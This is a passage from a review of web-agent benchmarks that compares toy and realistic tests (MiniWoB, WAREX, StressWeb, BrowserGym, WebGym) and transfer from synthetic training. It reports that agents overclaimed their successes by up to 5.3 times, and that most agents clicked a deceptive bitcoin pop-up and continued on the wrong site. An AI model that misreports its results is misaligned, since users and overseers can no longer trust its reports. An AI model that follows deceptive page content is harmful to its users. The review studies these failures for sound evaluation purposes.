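The prediction in the fourth column applies the per-part reliability from the three-part tasks to eight-part tasks. Both models did far worse than predicted. Unlike the agents of 2023, they did not depend on prompts tuned for each MiniWoB task, so such prompts cannot fully explain the drop.

The last column shows results with a remedy in which the model divides the instruction and the page into parts, tries actions for each part in a simulated browser, and retries those that fail. It then uses the successful attempts as examples when it works on the full page. This brought both models close to the success rate expected from compounding. The models could evidently do the separate parts but had trouble when all the parts were in view together. However, the method also checks and retries actions,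 so the smaller pages may explain only part of the improvement.

Splitting a page is easy when a program has assembled it from eight separate pieces, but Li and colleagues point out that real pages have no such clear boundaries and that the agent has to work them out. The models tested on these pages are also small. The largest, Qwen3-14B, still did much worse with eight parts than with seven, but the strongest models of 2026 may cope well. The *Odysseys* results make that plausible, because an agent that works productively for 200 steps has to keep track of a long request.

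### Adding network and server errors: WAREX

A MiniWoB++ page runs entirely in the browser, so no server can go down in the middle of a task. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) studies such failures by putting a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy passes most traffic through unchanged but can delay a response or replace it with an error page, so researchers can add faults to an existing benchmark without changing the agent or the site.

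They applied it to WebArena, REAL (a set of replicas of popular sites) and WebVoyager, whose tasks run on live websites. Each benchmark had its own agent, and all three agents used GPT-4o. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and showed an error page, while for a server error it returned the standard code 500. A person would normally reload the page in either case, so the team also tried adding an instruction to do that.

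| Condition | WebArena (660 tasks) | REAL (112 tasks) | WebVoyager (643 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

The agents mostly failed by giving up. On WebArena, runs with a network error averaged 3.2 steps, compared with 12.6 for runs without one, because the agent declared the task impossible. Server errors affected the WebVoyager agent less because, after an error, its harness sends it to Google, where it can start again.

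One added instruction almost removed the problem on WebVoyager and recovered about half of the loss on WebArena. On REAL it made little difference, though the numbers are tiny, since the change from 4.5% to 3.6% is from five tasks to four. Kara and colleagues give a much smaller gain for server errors on WebVoyager in their text than in their results table, so that figure needs caution.

The proxy could also delay the scripts that make a page's buttons work. The delays did not hurt agents' performance on WebVoyager, perhaps because live sites load so many scripts that a few late ones matter little, but they did on WebArena and REAL. The delay that agents could tolerate depended on the software that controlled the browser. Agents that used Playwright got worse after about five seconds, and the one that used Selenium got worse only after 30.

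A deceptive pop-up, added only on REAL, offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked to accept in 109 of 112 tasks, the small open model GPT-OSS in 110, and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents then continued the task on the wrong site, and one searched it for laptops. The agents usually dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Kara and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of agents recovering from faults, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, which would have very different consequences for a deployment.

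### Changing how the site behaves: StressWeb

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a wider range of disturbances. They had AI agents build ten working websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, and checked the sites by hand. They ran each of the 149 tasks once on the normal site and once under each of six disturbances. The scores below are the share of checkpoints passed, so an agent gets credit for a partly completed task. They are averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

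| Condition | What changes | Average score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 53.9% | |
| Noise | redundant or hidden elements in the DOM | 49.9% | −4.0 |
| Failure | 35% chance that an action has no effect | 46.2% | −7.7 |
| Chaos | text resized, elements rotated or moved | 45.8% | −8.1 |
| Pop-up | windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | −10.9 |
| Double click, announced | some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | −22.6 |
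| Double click, unannounced | the same without the notice | 26.2% | −27.7 |

People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They needed an average of seven steps on the normal sites and 10.3 when some actions failed, which is close to the 10.8 steps (7 / 0.65) expected if they simply repeated each action that had no effect.

Retrying greatly reduces how much errors compound. An agent that never retried would complete seven such steps only 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The models lost less than eight points, so they must have recovered from most of the failed actions. The agent repeated an identical action at least once in 83% of these runs, compared with 58% on the normal sites.

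The same habit hurt agents when buttons needed a double click, and 96% of those runs contained repeated actions. One agent repeated the same action 92 times in a row. Agents also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Bai and colleagues tried no remedy as such, but the notice on the page acted as a mild one and improved scores by about five points.

The disturbances affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.5% on the normal sites and Opus 4.5 scored 55.0%, but with the announced double click, Opus led by 39.0% to 31.6%. Model rankings from normal sites may therefore change when disturbances are added.

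The low scores on the normal sites make these drops harder to interpret. The models took about 50 to 80 steps for tasks that people finished in seven, so they were struggling before anyone disturbed the site. A more capable model's score might drop less, and the study does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### How often real sites fail

WAREX and StressWeb show how much a fault lowers an agent's success rate when it occurs. The expected drop on real sites also depends on *f*, the share of tasks in which the fault occurs. The overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without the fault, just as it is for a mix of task types. For the WebVoyager agent, network errors in 1% of tasks would lower the success rate from 42.0% to 41.6%, and errors in 20% of tasks would lower it to 34.0%.

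Neither study measures *f*. Kara and colleagues chose their faults based on research published between 2005 and 2011, which shows that these kinds of failure occurred but is too old to show how common they are today. Bai and colleagues set the 35% failure rate themselves, as a moderate level of stress, and describe their disturbances as controlled approximations of what happens on the web.

Even rough guesses at how often each fault occurs can change which one looks most important. The unannounced double click did the most damage in StressWeb, but few websites depend on double clicks, apart from some online file managers. If it affected one task in 100, it would lower the overall score by about 0.3 points. Pop-ups did less than half as much damage, but cookie notices and newsletter offers are common. If they interrupted half of all tasks, they would lower the score by about 5.5 points. Like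 pop-ups, slow pages and clicks that have no effect are probably among the faults to test first. Deceptive pop-ups need separate treatment because attackers can choose to target agents, which makes past frequency a poor guide.

Longer tasks also give faults more chances to occur. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a failed page load, a task of MiniWoB length has a 3.6% chance of at least one. The chance rises to 7.4% at the average Mind2Web length and to 26% at 30 steps. An agent that gives up at the first error page would fail about a quarter of the 30-step tasks, even if it made no mistakes of its own.

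## Comparing the same models on toy and realistic benchmarks

The experiments above changed one feature of a page or a task. A more direct way to judge a toy benchmark is to run the same models on it and on more realistic benchmarks, then compare the scores. The harness has to stay the same, because changing the prompt or page format can affect a score as much as changing the model.

### The BrowserGym experiment

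In December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues made such a comparison with BrowserGym, their common interface for web-agent benchmarks. They ran the same general-purpose agent with six models on eight benchmarks. The agent read the accessibility tree, wrote out its reasoning before each action and could refer to its earlier reasoning. It received screenshots only on VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve images.

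In this experiment, "MiniWoB" means the combined suite of 125 tasks. Each task was run five times, with at most ten steps per run.

**WebArena** has 812 tasks on private copies of six kinds of site: a forum, a shop, the shop's administration panel, the code-hosting service GitLab, an encyclopedia and a map. The evaluator resets the sites before testing each agent. Fixed rules check the final page, its address or the agent's answer, and a language model checks whether some answers have the right meaning.

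**WorkArena** covers office work in the business software ServiceNow. According to *WorkArena* (2024), the tasks run on real cloud instances of the product, which are free for developers. Level 1 (L1) tasks are single jobs, such as ordering a laptop or sorting a list. Level 2 (L2) tasks combine several steps, such as finding expense entries with duplicate descriptions and deleting all but the most expensive. A third level is harder.

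**AssistantBench** is the only one of the eight benchmarks that uses the open web. Its 214 questions take a person a long time to answer, and the answers are spread over more than 525 pages on 258 websites.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors. WebLINX, in the last row, consists of recorded human sessions on real websites, and the agent has to predict each next action.

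| Benchmark | Runs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 625 | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 67.8 ± 1.9 | 64.6 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 1.9 | 57.6 ± 2.0 | 56.6 ± 2.0 |
| WorkArena L1 | 330 | 56.4 ± 2.7 | 56.7 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 2.7 | 45.5 ± 2.7 | 27.9 ± 2.5 | 27.0 ± 2.4 |
| WorkArena L2 | 235 | 39.1 ± 3.2 | 14.9 ± 2.3 | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 8.5 ± 1.8 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
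| WebArena | 812 | 36.2 ± 1.7 | 28.6 ± 1.6 | 24.0 ± 1.5 | 31.4 ± 1.6 | 18.4 ± 1.4 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| AssistantBench | 181 | 5.2 ± 1.5 | 6.9 ± 2.2 | 3.9 ± 1.0 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 2.8 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 1.0 |
| WebLINX | 2,650 | 13.7 ± 0.6 | 12.5 ± 0.6 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 0.6 | 8.9 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 0.6 |

Researchers still like MiniWoB partly because it is cheap to run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a MiniWoB run cost about 4 cents and a WorkArena L2 run about $1.27.

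### Success rates do not carry over

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 69.8% of the MiniWoB runs, 36.2% of the WebArena tasks and 5.2% of the AssistantBench tasks. The MiniWoB score overestimates the model's success rate on WebArena by about 34 points and on AssistantBench by about 65.

Task length does not account for the differences. Claude took an average of 3.7 steps on MiniWoB and 6.8 on WebArena. If its error rate per step were the same on both, it would succeed on about 52% of WebArena tasks, well above its actual rate. On WorkArena L2, where it took an average of 33.8 steps, the same calculation gives 4%, but the actual rate was 39.1%.

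The 5.2% also doesn't measure how well the model could do on the open web. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out that their agent was not designed for finding information, and that the best agent on the AssistantBench leaderboard scored 27% at the time. Some websites also block automated visitors. Scores on the realistic benchmarks therefore depend on the harness. They also depend on the checker, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers for web tasks often reject runs that succeeded.

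### Working out rank agreement

The order of the models may still carry over. Rank agreement is the extent to which two benchmarks order the same models alike, whatever the scores. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Rank the *n* models on each benchmark, with 1 for the best.
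2. For each model, subtract one rank from the other to get the difference *d*.
3. Square the differences and add them up.
4. Put the sum into the formula *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

| Model | MiniWoB rank | WebArena rank | *d*² | AssistantBench rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| o1-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
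| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **6** | | **4** |

Across the six models, the Spearman rank correlation with MiniWoB is 0.83 for WebArena, 0.89 for both AssistantBench and WorkArena L1, and 0.94 for WorkArena L2. It is much lower for WebLINX, about 0.55, mainly because Llama 3.1 405B came third on MiniWoB and last on WebLINX. But WebLINX scores how closely an action matches the one a person took, so a model can lose points for a different action that would also have worked.

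These coefficients are high for such small pages, and about as high as those among the realistic benchmarks. WebArena's coefficient is 0.83 with AssistantBench, 0.83 with WorkArena L1 and 0.94 with L2, so in this experiment MiniWoB scores predicted the models' order on the other two benchmarks at least as well as WebArena scores did.

### How much weight the coefficients can bear

Six models can be ranked in 720 ways. Of these, 21 have a rank correlation of at least 0.83 with a given order, so a random ranking would reach that figure about 3% of the time. Some real agreement is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

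Three pairs of models have MiniWoB scores too close to rank reliably: Claude and o1-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Each pair differs by two points or less, and the standard error of the difference is between 2.6 and 2.8 points, assuming independent runs. A rerun could easily swap the order within any pair, and the coefficient with WebArena ranges from 0.66 to 0.94 depending on which pairs swap. The order on AssistantBench is even less certain. Only 4.8 points separate the best model from the worst, and the standard errors go up to 2.4, so the coefficient of 0.89 for that benchmark owes more to chance than to measured differences between the models.

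The two weakest models also raise the coefficient. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini came fifth and sixth on both MiniWoB and WebArena, as expected, since they are the smaller models in their families. Without them, the coefficient falls from 0.83 to 0.40. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but people choosing a web agent usually compare strong models, and for those there is little evidence that the two benchmarks agree.

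As with AutumnBench, a high coefficient also means more if unrelated tests give lower ones. One part of *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of the visual skills that agents need, had a coefficient of 0.895 with an interactive benchmark of similar content, over 12 models. AgentVQA's ranking had lower coefficients with a general test of image understanding (0.67), a set of science questions (0.59) and questions about charts (0.44). The BrowserGym experiment has no outside test for this kind of comparison.

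### Gaps that the ranking hides

Rank agreement does not measure the size of the gaps between models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same on MiniWoB (63.8% and 64.6%), but GPT-4o led by 7.4 points on WebArena, more than three standard errors. They were close again on both levels of WorkArena, so GPT-4o's lead did not hold across realistic tasks. Claude and o1-mini were two points apart on MiniWoB and 24 points apart on WorkArena L2. The gap between the best and worst models was 13 points on MiniWoB and 38 on L2.

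For someone deciding whether a better model is worth its price, the size of the gap between models' scores matters more than their ranking. Claude did only slightly better than o1-mini on MiniWoB, but it completed more than twice as many of the longer office tasks.

The models' order can also depend on what the agent is allowed to see. On VisualWebArena, where the agent had screenshots, GPT-4o scored 26.7% and Claude 21.0%, the reverse of their order on MiniWoB. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues left screenshots out of MiniWoB because they judged them unnecessary, but *OpenHands* describes part of the suite as needing vision. If that is right, the text-only MiniWoB scores partly reflect what is missing from the accessibility tree.

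### Comparisons with newer models

In August 2025, jaiswala, a contributor to the BrowserGym leaderboard, submitted scores in *new-results* for the same agent running on six later models.

| Model | MiniWoB | WorkArena L1 | WorkArena L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 79.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0% | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.7% | 63.3% | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 50.9% | 11.5% |
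| GPT-5-nano | 64.8% | 40.6% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.0% | 38.5% | 2.6% |

MiniWoB and WorkArena L2 rank these six models in the same order, so the rank correlation coefficient is 1. This means little, because the top three are within 0.8 points of each other on MiniWoB, with standard errors of 1.8, so their order there is a matter of luck. On L2 they are up to 29 points apart. If the top three had come out in reverse order on MiniWoB, which is nearly as likely, the coefficient would have been 0.77.

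Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, the best score with this agent rose by 30 points on WorkArena L2 but only 1.7 points on MiniWoB, so most of the improvement would not have been visible from MiniWoB alone.

GPT-5 also did better on WorkArena L1 than on MiniWoB. It had up to 30 steps per task on WorkArena L1 instead of the usual 15, which may have helped. But two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, show the same pattern, so toy benchmarks are not always easier.

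Lù and Reddy report those results in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. They used the BrowserGym agent to compare models ranging from two-billion-parameter models to the Gemini models of 2026. The WebArena figures are for the 381 tasks in the benchmark's test split.

| Model | MiniWoB | WebArena | WorkArena L1 | WorkArena L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 53.8% | 79.4% | 40.0% |
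| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 51.2% | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9% | 41.5% | 57.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.1% | 24.1% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

All seven models again rank in the same order on MiniWoB and WebArena. This agreement is more convincing than in the earlier experiments, though four of the models are different sizes from one family, which almost any test would rank correctly. Models with similar scores on MiniWoB again differ much more on the other benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash Lite differ by 0.6 points on MiniWoB, 9 on WebArena and about 20 on both levels of WorkArena.

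With two generations of models, one can check whether a conversion formula would work. A straight line fitted to the six models of 2024 gives

WebArena score ≈ 1.26 × MiniWoB score − 54

The line predicts 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (actual score 54%), 40% for Gemini 3 Pro (51%) and 26% for Qwen3.5-9B (31%). For Qwen3.5-2B it predicts a score below zero. Newer models do better on WebArena than older ones with the same MiniWoB score would have, so a formula fitted to one generation soon predicts scores that are too low. The reason may be real progress on longer tasks, or that WebArena has leaked into training data. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues raised the possibility of a leak in 2024, when a newer version of GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena and an older one had scored 23.5% with a very similar agent.

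None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark with text, images, audio and video, tests twelve models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, through BrowserGym. Running the same twelve on MiniWoB would be cheap and would double the number of models in the original comparison.

### What changes when the harness changes

All the coefficients above come from one agent design, and on WebArena the design can matter more than the model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in the general-purpose agent, whereas *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists the specialised agent OpAgent at 71.6% with the same model. This gap of 20 points is about twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, although the 51.2% and 71.6% scores cover different sets of WebArena tasks. Another specialised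 agent, ColorBrowserAgent, reached 71.2% with GPT-5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people complete about 78%.

A good harness can therefore reverse the ranking of models. The survey mentions an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B that scored higher on WebArena than several larger models did in BrowserGym. A MiniWoB ranking obtained with one harness is weak evidence of which model will be best with another.

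The same model can score differently on a realistic benchmark in two studies. *WebWorld* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated web, reports that GPT-4o scores 64.3% on MiniWoB++ and 26.6% on WebArena. The MiniWoB++ score is within half a point of the BrowserGym result, but the WebArena score is almost five points lower. WebArena's checkers may cause part of this variation. Researchers have since released an audited version, WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses for that reason.

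Extending the comparison with scores from published papers is also hard, because few agents have results on every benchmark. For example, *WebChallenger* (2026) compares agents on four benchmarks, none of which is MiniWoB, and gives a GPT-5 score only for WorkArena L1.

### Whether toy success is necessary or sufficient

People who cite MiniWoB scores often assume either that an agent must master toy pages before it can cope with real ones, or that mastering toy pages is enough.

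A model can do well on WorkArena without a high overall score on MiniWoB. GPT-5 completed 79% of WorkArena L1 and 69% of L2 but scored 71.5% on MiniWoB. Lù and Reddy's breakdown of Gemini 3.1 Pro's MiniWoB results by skill shows why. The model completed 99% of the workflow tasks, 88% of the clicking tasks and 85% of the typing tasks, but only 16% of the tasks that involve dragging. The 55 dragging runs alone lower its overall score from 83% to 77%. The harness may be partly responsible, since the standard set of actions lets the agent drag one element onto another but not to a chosen point on the page.

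Many other MiniWoB tasks have just as little to do with ordinary websites. An agent that can't find the angle between two lines or follow a moving circle may still be able to order a laptop. The average weights every task equally, so an angle puzzle counts as much as a login form. Reasoning tasks hardly separate the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-4B both scored 64.8% on them, although Gemini completed more than twice as many WebArena tasks.

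The idea is more plausible for basic skills, since it would be odd if an agent that could not type into an empty form could type into a crowded one. Qwen3.5-2B completed 19% of the clicking tasks and 4% of the typing tasks on MiniWoB, and scored 3% on WebArena and 4% on WorkArena L1. No model in these experiments did badly at clicking and typing on toy pages but well on realistic ones. However, one very weak model is not much evidence, because it would probably fail any test.

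Success on toy tasks does not guarantee success on realistic ones, even when the toy tasks are chosen to resemble them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 95% of the workflow tasks in MiniWoB, the closest MiniWoB has to office work, but only 21% of the tasks in WorkArena L2. On WorkArena L1, it completed 94% of the catalogue-ordering tasks, 32% of the list-filtering tasks and 10% of the list-sorting tasks. All three kinds of task consist of clicking and typing, and on toy pages the model completed 85% of the clicking tasks and about 80% of the typing tasks. It apparently did not understand how ServiceNow's lists work, which MiniWoB does not test. *OpenHands* gives another reason for the gap: MiniWoB++ instructions tend to spell out the low-level steps, whereas a WebArena agent has to work out the steps itself.

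Task-specific prompts further weaken the link between toy and realistic scores. Synapse, which used GPT-3.5 with prompts tailored to MiniWoB++ tasks, scored 98.5% on that benchmark in 2023, while GPT-5 scored 71.5% in a general-purpose agent. The two systems ran on different sets of tasks, but few people would choose GPT-3.5 over GPT-5 as the basis for a web agent. Synapse's success rate fell to about 25% on CompWoB's combined tasks. A MiniWoB score is therefore most useful for comparing models when none of them has had task-specific help.

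Averages can refute the claim that toy success is sufficient for real success, but properly testing whether it is sufficient or necessary requires matched pairs of tasks. An evaluator could pair MiniWoB's form-filling tasks with WorkArena's record-creation tasks and count, for each model, how often it passes both, fails both, passes only the toy version or passes only the real one. Many toy-only passes would count against sufficiency, and many real-only passes would count against necessity. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues have released the full records of their runs, so testing the six models of 2024 this way would require only matching the tasks, not new experiments.

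## Testing whether training on synthetic tasks carries over to real websites

Training on a toy benchmark can improve a model's performance on real websites even if its benchmark score doesn't predict that performance. Suppose training on small synthetic pages raises a model's success rate from 60% to 95% on those pages and from 20% to 28% on real websites. The 95% is useless as a forecast for real sites, but the training still added eight percentage points there. CompWoB hints at this effect, though only on toy tasks. Agents fine-tuned on single MiniWoB tasks scored below prompted agents on MiniWoB but about 30 percentage points above them on combined tasks.

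The model comparisons in the previous section cannot detect this kind of transfer, because it concerns one model before and after training. The evaluator trains one copy of the model on synthetic pages, keeps another copy as a control, and runs both on real sites. If *s*₁ is the trained copy's success rate on real sites and *s*₀ is the control's, then

transfer gain = *s*₁ − *s*₀

The test compares two copies of a model on real websites, one trained on the synthetic tasks and the other a control. The score on the synthetic pages isn't used. Ideally the control gets the same amount of training on something else, because almost any fine-tuning can help a model, for instance by teaching it the action format that the harness accepts. If the claim is about unfamiliar websites, neither copy should have trained on the test sites.

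### Early tests on a flight form and a shop

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2018, from their experiment with the Alaska Airlines form, that their method "can handle long horizons on real-world websites". Their agent earned an average reward of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for the best agent of Shi and colleagues. That is impressive because an agent acting at random would have had less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of any reward on this form. On the harder version, their agent earned 0.86.

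The form was less realistic than the conclusion suggests. The researchers replaced the airline's server with a script and fixed the date at 1 March 2017, so neither the responses nor the calendar changed as they would on the live site. With partial credit, an agent that always filled in six of the seven fields correctly would average 0.86 without ever submitting a correct search.

More importantly for transfer, the agent trained on the form itself. The experiment therefore shows that a training method developed on small pages also worked on a larger one, but not that anything an agent learned on the small pages helped with the larger one.

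In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved a trained agent from a simulation to live sites. They built a mock shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and collected 12,087 written requests, such as one for waterproof black-and-blue trainers under $90. The agent has to search, compare products, pick options and buy. Their best agent learned from human demonstrations and then by trial and error. In the simulation, it completed 28.7% of the requests, compared with 59.6% for expert workers and 9.6% for a rule that searches for the request's full text and buys the first result.

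The team then ran agents trained in the mock shop on amazon.com and ebay.com. The agents performed about equally well on both, despite the different products and search engines, and consistently beat the simple rule. This is evidence of transfer, since eBay was a new shop.

However, the harness made transfer to real shops much easier. WebShop has only four kinds of page, and the agent trains on a simplified text version of them with two kinds of action, searching and choosing a text button. A translation program can convert a real shop's pages into the same format, so the agent does not have to process the original pages. The skills that carried over were wording a search and matching a product to a request. The experiment gives little evidence about whether training on toy pages prepares an agent for awkward menus or 50,000 tokens of HTML.

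*A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) describes a system for real websites that combines the three abilities in its title. Success by such a system can't by itself show whether training on synthetic tasks carries over, because planning, page reading and program writing may all contribute regardless of what the agent was trained on.

### Generated tasks on 150,000 real sites

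Synthetic training does not have to mean synthetic pages. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, kept the websites real and had language models produce everything else. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model sees a site's address and either writes a task for it or rejects the site as unsuitable. Of a million popular sites, about 150,000 remained.
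2. An agent built on Llama 3.1 70B attempts the task on the live site, with at most ten actions.
3. A language model looks at the final page and the recent actions and estimates the probability that the agent succeeded. It was certain of success in 16.7% of cases.
4. A filter keeps the runs in which the judge was certain, the agent took at least three actions, and no error or Captcha got in the way.

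This left 7,463 demonstrations. The researchers set 500 aside at random as a test of "diverse" sites and used the others for training.

Agents trained on all the human demonstrations in Mind2Web or WebLINX, which cover roughly 150 popular sites, did poorly on the 500 new demonstrations. Replacing a fifth of the training examples with examples from the pipeline raised step accuracy by 156.3% for the Mind2Web agent and 149.0% for the WebLINX agent. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks the right element and performs the right action on it.

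Both figures are relative gains. A rise of 156.3% multiplies the old rate by 2.563, so it could take an agent from 10% to about 26% or from 30% to about 77%. Trabucco and colleagues show the absolute rates only as bars in a chart, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the agents trained on human data alone must have scored at most 39% (1 / 2.563) on Mind2Web and 40% (1 / 2.49) on WebLINX. At 40% per step, an agent would get three steps in a row right only about 6% of the time, if errors were independent. Step accuracy therefore makes an agent look better than the success rates in earlier sections do.

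The test set probably favours the generated data. The same pipeline produced the 500 test demonstrations and the extra training examples, so both reflect one agent's behaviour on one style of task. The test also contains only tasks this agent appeared to solve. Some of those solutions are probably wrong, because when people checked a sample of runs, about 13% of those the judge had passed with full confidence were failures.

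Adding generated data helped less on the official, human-made Mind2Web and WebLINX tests as the amount of human training data grew.

| Human actions in the training data | Relative gain on Mind2Web | Relative gain on WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89.5% | 122.1% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 24.6% |
| 128 | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 12.1% | not given |
| All available | no clear gain | no clear gain |

Trabucco and colleagues conclude from the last row that generated data may be unnecessary when there are enough human demonstrations. They interpret the much larger gain on their own 500 demonstrations as better generalisation to diverse sites. They may well be right, but much of the gain could instead have come from learning the pipeline's style. Human demonstrations on a sample of the less popular sites would distinguish the two explanations.

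A later version of the study reports the benefit in completed tasks, which makes it easier to interpret. According to *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the small model Qwen3-1.7B completed 11.5% of the test tasks before training on the generated data and 56% afterwards. That is a gain of 44.5 percentage points, a more useful figure than the relative gain of 387%. Both completion rates rely on a single judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B. The article also compares the trained model with three larger ones on WebVoyager's live-site tasks. According to two of the four judges used, it completed more tasks than two of the larger models.

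The tasks also cover only part of what people do on websites. The task-writing model had instructions to avoid anything that required an account or changed a site's state, so the agents practised looking things up but not ordering, booking or deleting.

### WebGym and the value of variety

The largest open training set of this kind is *WebGym*, by Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *StressWeb*. It has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 real websites. About half the tasks come from the pipeline just described, and nearly all the rest come from another synthetic set covering only 13 sites. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric listing the facts a correct answer must contain, and the number of facts serves as the difficulty level. GPT-4o also created easier tasks from some of the hard ones by writing a new task around part of the rubric.

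During training, the agent, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that works from screenshots, attempted tasks on live sites. GPT-4o judged each run against the rubric, and the training made the actions in successful runs more likely.

This test is stronger than the one in the earlier study because each of its 1,167 tasks is on a different website, and the researchers removed every training task on those sites. Using one task per site also avoids the clustering that reduces the effective sample size of most web benchmarks. The agent's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. The standard error of the second figure is about 1.4 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 16.7-point gain. This is good evidence that training on many real sites helps an agent on sites it has never visited, at least when GPT-4o judges success.

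Bai and colleagues also varied the training set to find out what mattered.

| Training set-up | Best success rate on unseen sites |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% |
| Mostly medium and hard tasks, half the subject areas removed | 31.0% |
| Mostly medium and hard tasks, all subject areas | 34.5% |
| Only medium tasks | 35.0% |
| Only easy tasks | 36.9% |
| Tasks drawn at random from the whole set | 38.2% |
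| The same, with fewer steps allowed per task | 42.9% |

Removing half the subject areas from the training tasks lowered the agent's score on new sites by 3.5 points. The remaining tasks were less varied, but a shortage of tasks does not explain the drop, because about 150,000 remained and the agent made only 36,000 attempts. This matters for MiniWoB++, whose hundred or so pages can be filled with new names and numbers indefinitely but vary very little themselves.

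Training on easy tasks alone worked slightly better than training on medium tasks alone, which is more encouraging for simple benchmarks. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of easy tasks, which span many websites, whereas an agent that trains mostly on harder tasks sees the same ones repeatedly and overfits. But only the request is easy in these tasks. An agent asked to "find the date of the next Baden Marathon" still has to navigate a real site and its menus, while a typical MiniWoB++ task has both a simple request and a simple page.

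The largest single gain, almost five points, came from lowering the training step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. Bai and colleagues suggest that the tighter limits stop the agent from learning from long, wandering runs that happen to succeed. So two teams could train on identical tasks and report quite different amounts of transfer just because their step limits differed.

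Gaps of one or two points in the table, such as the one between easy and random tasks, could be luck, because most set-ups had only one training run. Each figure is also the highest score a training run reached on the test set, and the researchers built the final set-up from the options that scored best on that same test set, which tends to inflate the best result.

### Training on generated websites

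Live sites are awkward to train on. In the *WebGym* experiments, more and more sites blocked the agent as training went on, and the team had to keep a list of sites to avoid. Several groups in 2026 generated whole websites for training, as the *StressWeb* team did for testing.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent running GPT-5.2 uses screenshots of a real site to write a working imitation, with scripts to start and reset it. The imitation's functions are structured like the original's, but the two sites are not identical. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines generated sites with recordings of real ones. It replays saved network traffic, much as Shi and colleagues did in 2017, but at the scale of thousands of environments.

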